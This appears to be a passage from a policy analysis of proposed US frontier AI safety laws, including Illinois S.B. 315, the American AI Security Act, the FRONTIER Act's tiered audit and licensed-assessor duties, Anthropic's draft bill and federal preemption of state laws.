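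Illinois goes further with S.B. 315, which ML Strategies, a consultancy, calls the first state requirement for yearly independent audits of frontier models. The evidence that auditors can do this work comes mainly from assessments at companies that invited them in. Illinois could fill part of this gap in 2027 by having two firms each audit the same willing developer. The state would learn how long an audit takes and whether the firms find the same problems. The required audits would start in 2028 whatever the results, but officials could use the findings to write guidance for auditors.

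#### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer supports compulsory testing because companies that volunteer are a poor guide to how others will behave. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model, he argued in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* that responsible companies would work with the government to protect vulnerable organisations, but that the country couldn't rely on every company to do so. This is a good reason to make testing compulsory whatever the results of a trial, but it is much less useful for judging whether the NSA can evaluate a model properly in 30 days.

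The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to their models, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes the agency's access as full. The review would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

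The federal government has been testing models since 2024, so it may already know how often it received adequate access, how long its evaluations took and how many it couldn't finish. Congress could ask for those figures before setting the length of the review. The figures wouldn't reveal anything about how a model works, so there is little reason to keep them secret.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would phase in duties by the size of the company. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July as one part of their longer draft, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers:

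- **Frontier developers**, which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, must publish a report with each new model.
- **Large frontier developers**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit.
- **Very large frontier developers**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also hire a licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months.

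The audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the licensed assessor has to judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. The bill sets no numerical threshold for that judgment. The standard is whether precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, taking into account the size and likelihood of both. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a company meets this standard.

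Assessors would propose their own methods when they applied for a licence from a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that its plan was adequate. Before granting one, the department could have two applicants assess the same volunteer company, then compare their reports. Very large developers would hire their own assessors, so without such a check they could look for the most lenient one.

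The bill would let the Under Secretary catch lenient assessors by ordering another assessment to reproduce or validate a finding, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat re-checked pollution readings. Assessors would also have to send their reports to the company and the government at the same time, so the company couldn't edit the government's copy first.

The timetable partly follows the order of the six steps. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the main regulations, so if the bill became law on 1 March 2027, they would be due by 28 August. The duty to hire an assessor starts no earlier than one year after the department first licenses an assessor that can take a client. If that happened in January 2028, the duty would start in January 2029 at the earliest.

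The link to capacity prevents a duty that nobody could fulfil, but it has two weaknesses. The countdown to the duty would start for every very large developer even if the only assessor had room for just one client. And if no applicant qualified for a licence, the duty would never start. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether there were enough assessors, so Congress would at least know about a shortage. It would be safer for the law to set a final date for the duty to start, with government staff carrying out the assessments if no private assessor was ready.

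A company could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an assessor or give it access. A year-long violation could cost up to $365 million, over a fifth of average yearly revenue for a company at the bottom of the top tier. The bill mostly doesn't require companies to pass the evaluation, and a bad assessment carries no fine in itself. The company has 14 days to tell the assessor how it will respond to the recommendations, and the assessor then has seven days to say whether that is enough. However, regulations could make some corrections compulsory, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

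That may be the right place to start. Because there is no agreed method for judging a whole company, heavy fines for a poor result would punish some companies for an assessor's mistakes. The regular reports could also provide the data for setting a threshold later.

#### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft would give officials even less discretion. The law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), says that outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review developers and their models. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a listed kind. Only the department could try to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near-term, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come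 from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Baker Botts observes that no incident reported so far has caused damage on this scale. The power could still be useful, because the test is foreseeable harm and the purpose is to act before it happens. But the department would have to convince a judge that a disaster was likely without a past disaster as evidence. The draft bill appears to give officials a much narrower power than Anthropic's earlier June framework, which Khan describes as a testing system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

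The draft would impose real duties on Anthropic. But because a company subject to assessment proposed the limits of $1 billion and 50 people, Congress should ask for evidence that they are set at the right levels and invite other proposals before adopting them.

#### Replacing state laws with a federal one

Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A single federal rule would spare companies from following several different ones. But Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws before the federal system was ready. If the FRONTIER Act became law in March 2027, large developers wouldn't have to publish their frameworks under it until March 2028. If Congress overrode SB 53 immediately, California's publication duty would end a year before the federal one began. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty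 in force until the matching federal duty started.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws. The new version would also require more incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed federal standards, continuous testing and independent audits, but had not written a bill or settled on penalties when she published her plan in October.

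### Whether the rule locks in current practice

A rule based on voluntary practice may do little more than require what the leading companies already do. Such a rule is easy to pass because the most influential companies have little reason to oppose it. CSIS's comparison of the state bills suggests that this has happened in the United States.

Such a rule can still be useful because it obliges lagging companies to catch up and stops the leaders from quietly dropping a precaution when it becomes inconvenient. AEI similarly argues that compulsory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments.

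But a law that makes companies follow their own frameworks can also reward them for promising less. Suppose one company promises not to release a model that scores above 20 on a hacking test, while another sets its limit at 40. Both then release a model that scores 30. The models are equally dangerous, but the first company has broken its framework and may be fined, while the second has complied. A company that expected such a law would have a reason to weaken its framework before the law took effect. A common minimum for every framework would reduce this problem, so the regulations the FRONTIER Act calls for could matter more than the duty to publish.

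The usual reply is that the government can start with what companies already do and raise the standard on a schedule. Singapore shows that this is possible, since it is raising its requirement for routers from Level 1 to Level 2. But Level 2 will take effect more than six years after Level 1 became compulsory, and frontier developers would replace their models many times in that period.

A schedule in the law for raising the standard is stronger than a promise to review the rule, because the standard rises unless somebody acts to stop it. A review can end with no change, so companies need only persuade the agency to leave the rule alone. The FRONTIER Act relies on reviews. The Under Secretary must reconsider the minimum requirements for frameworks every year but can decide that no update is needed. Regulation can only raise the financial and computing limits that determine which companies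 are covered, so the government could exempt companies as costs changed but would need a new law to bring in smaller ones.

Fixed increases also carry a risk, because legislators may choose future standards that turn out to be impossible or pointless. The law could let the agency postpone an increase once, for up to a year, if it published its evidence. While the current standard was in force, the agency could also run a short voluntary trial of the next one to check whether it was achievable and useful.

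A schedule also can't easily turn one kind of duty into another. Legislators can cut the time for reporting an incident from 72 hours to 24, or lower the score at which a model needs stronger safeguards, but no similar adjustment turns a duty to publish a safety framework into a requirement for independent testing. Singapore could move to Level 2 relatively easily because that level already existed and manufacturers could apply for it. If legislators want compulsory testing of frontier models within a few years, somebody has to develop and try out the test now, while the law still requires only disclosure.
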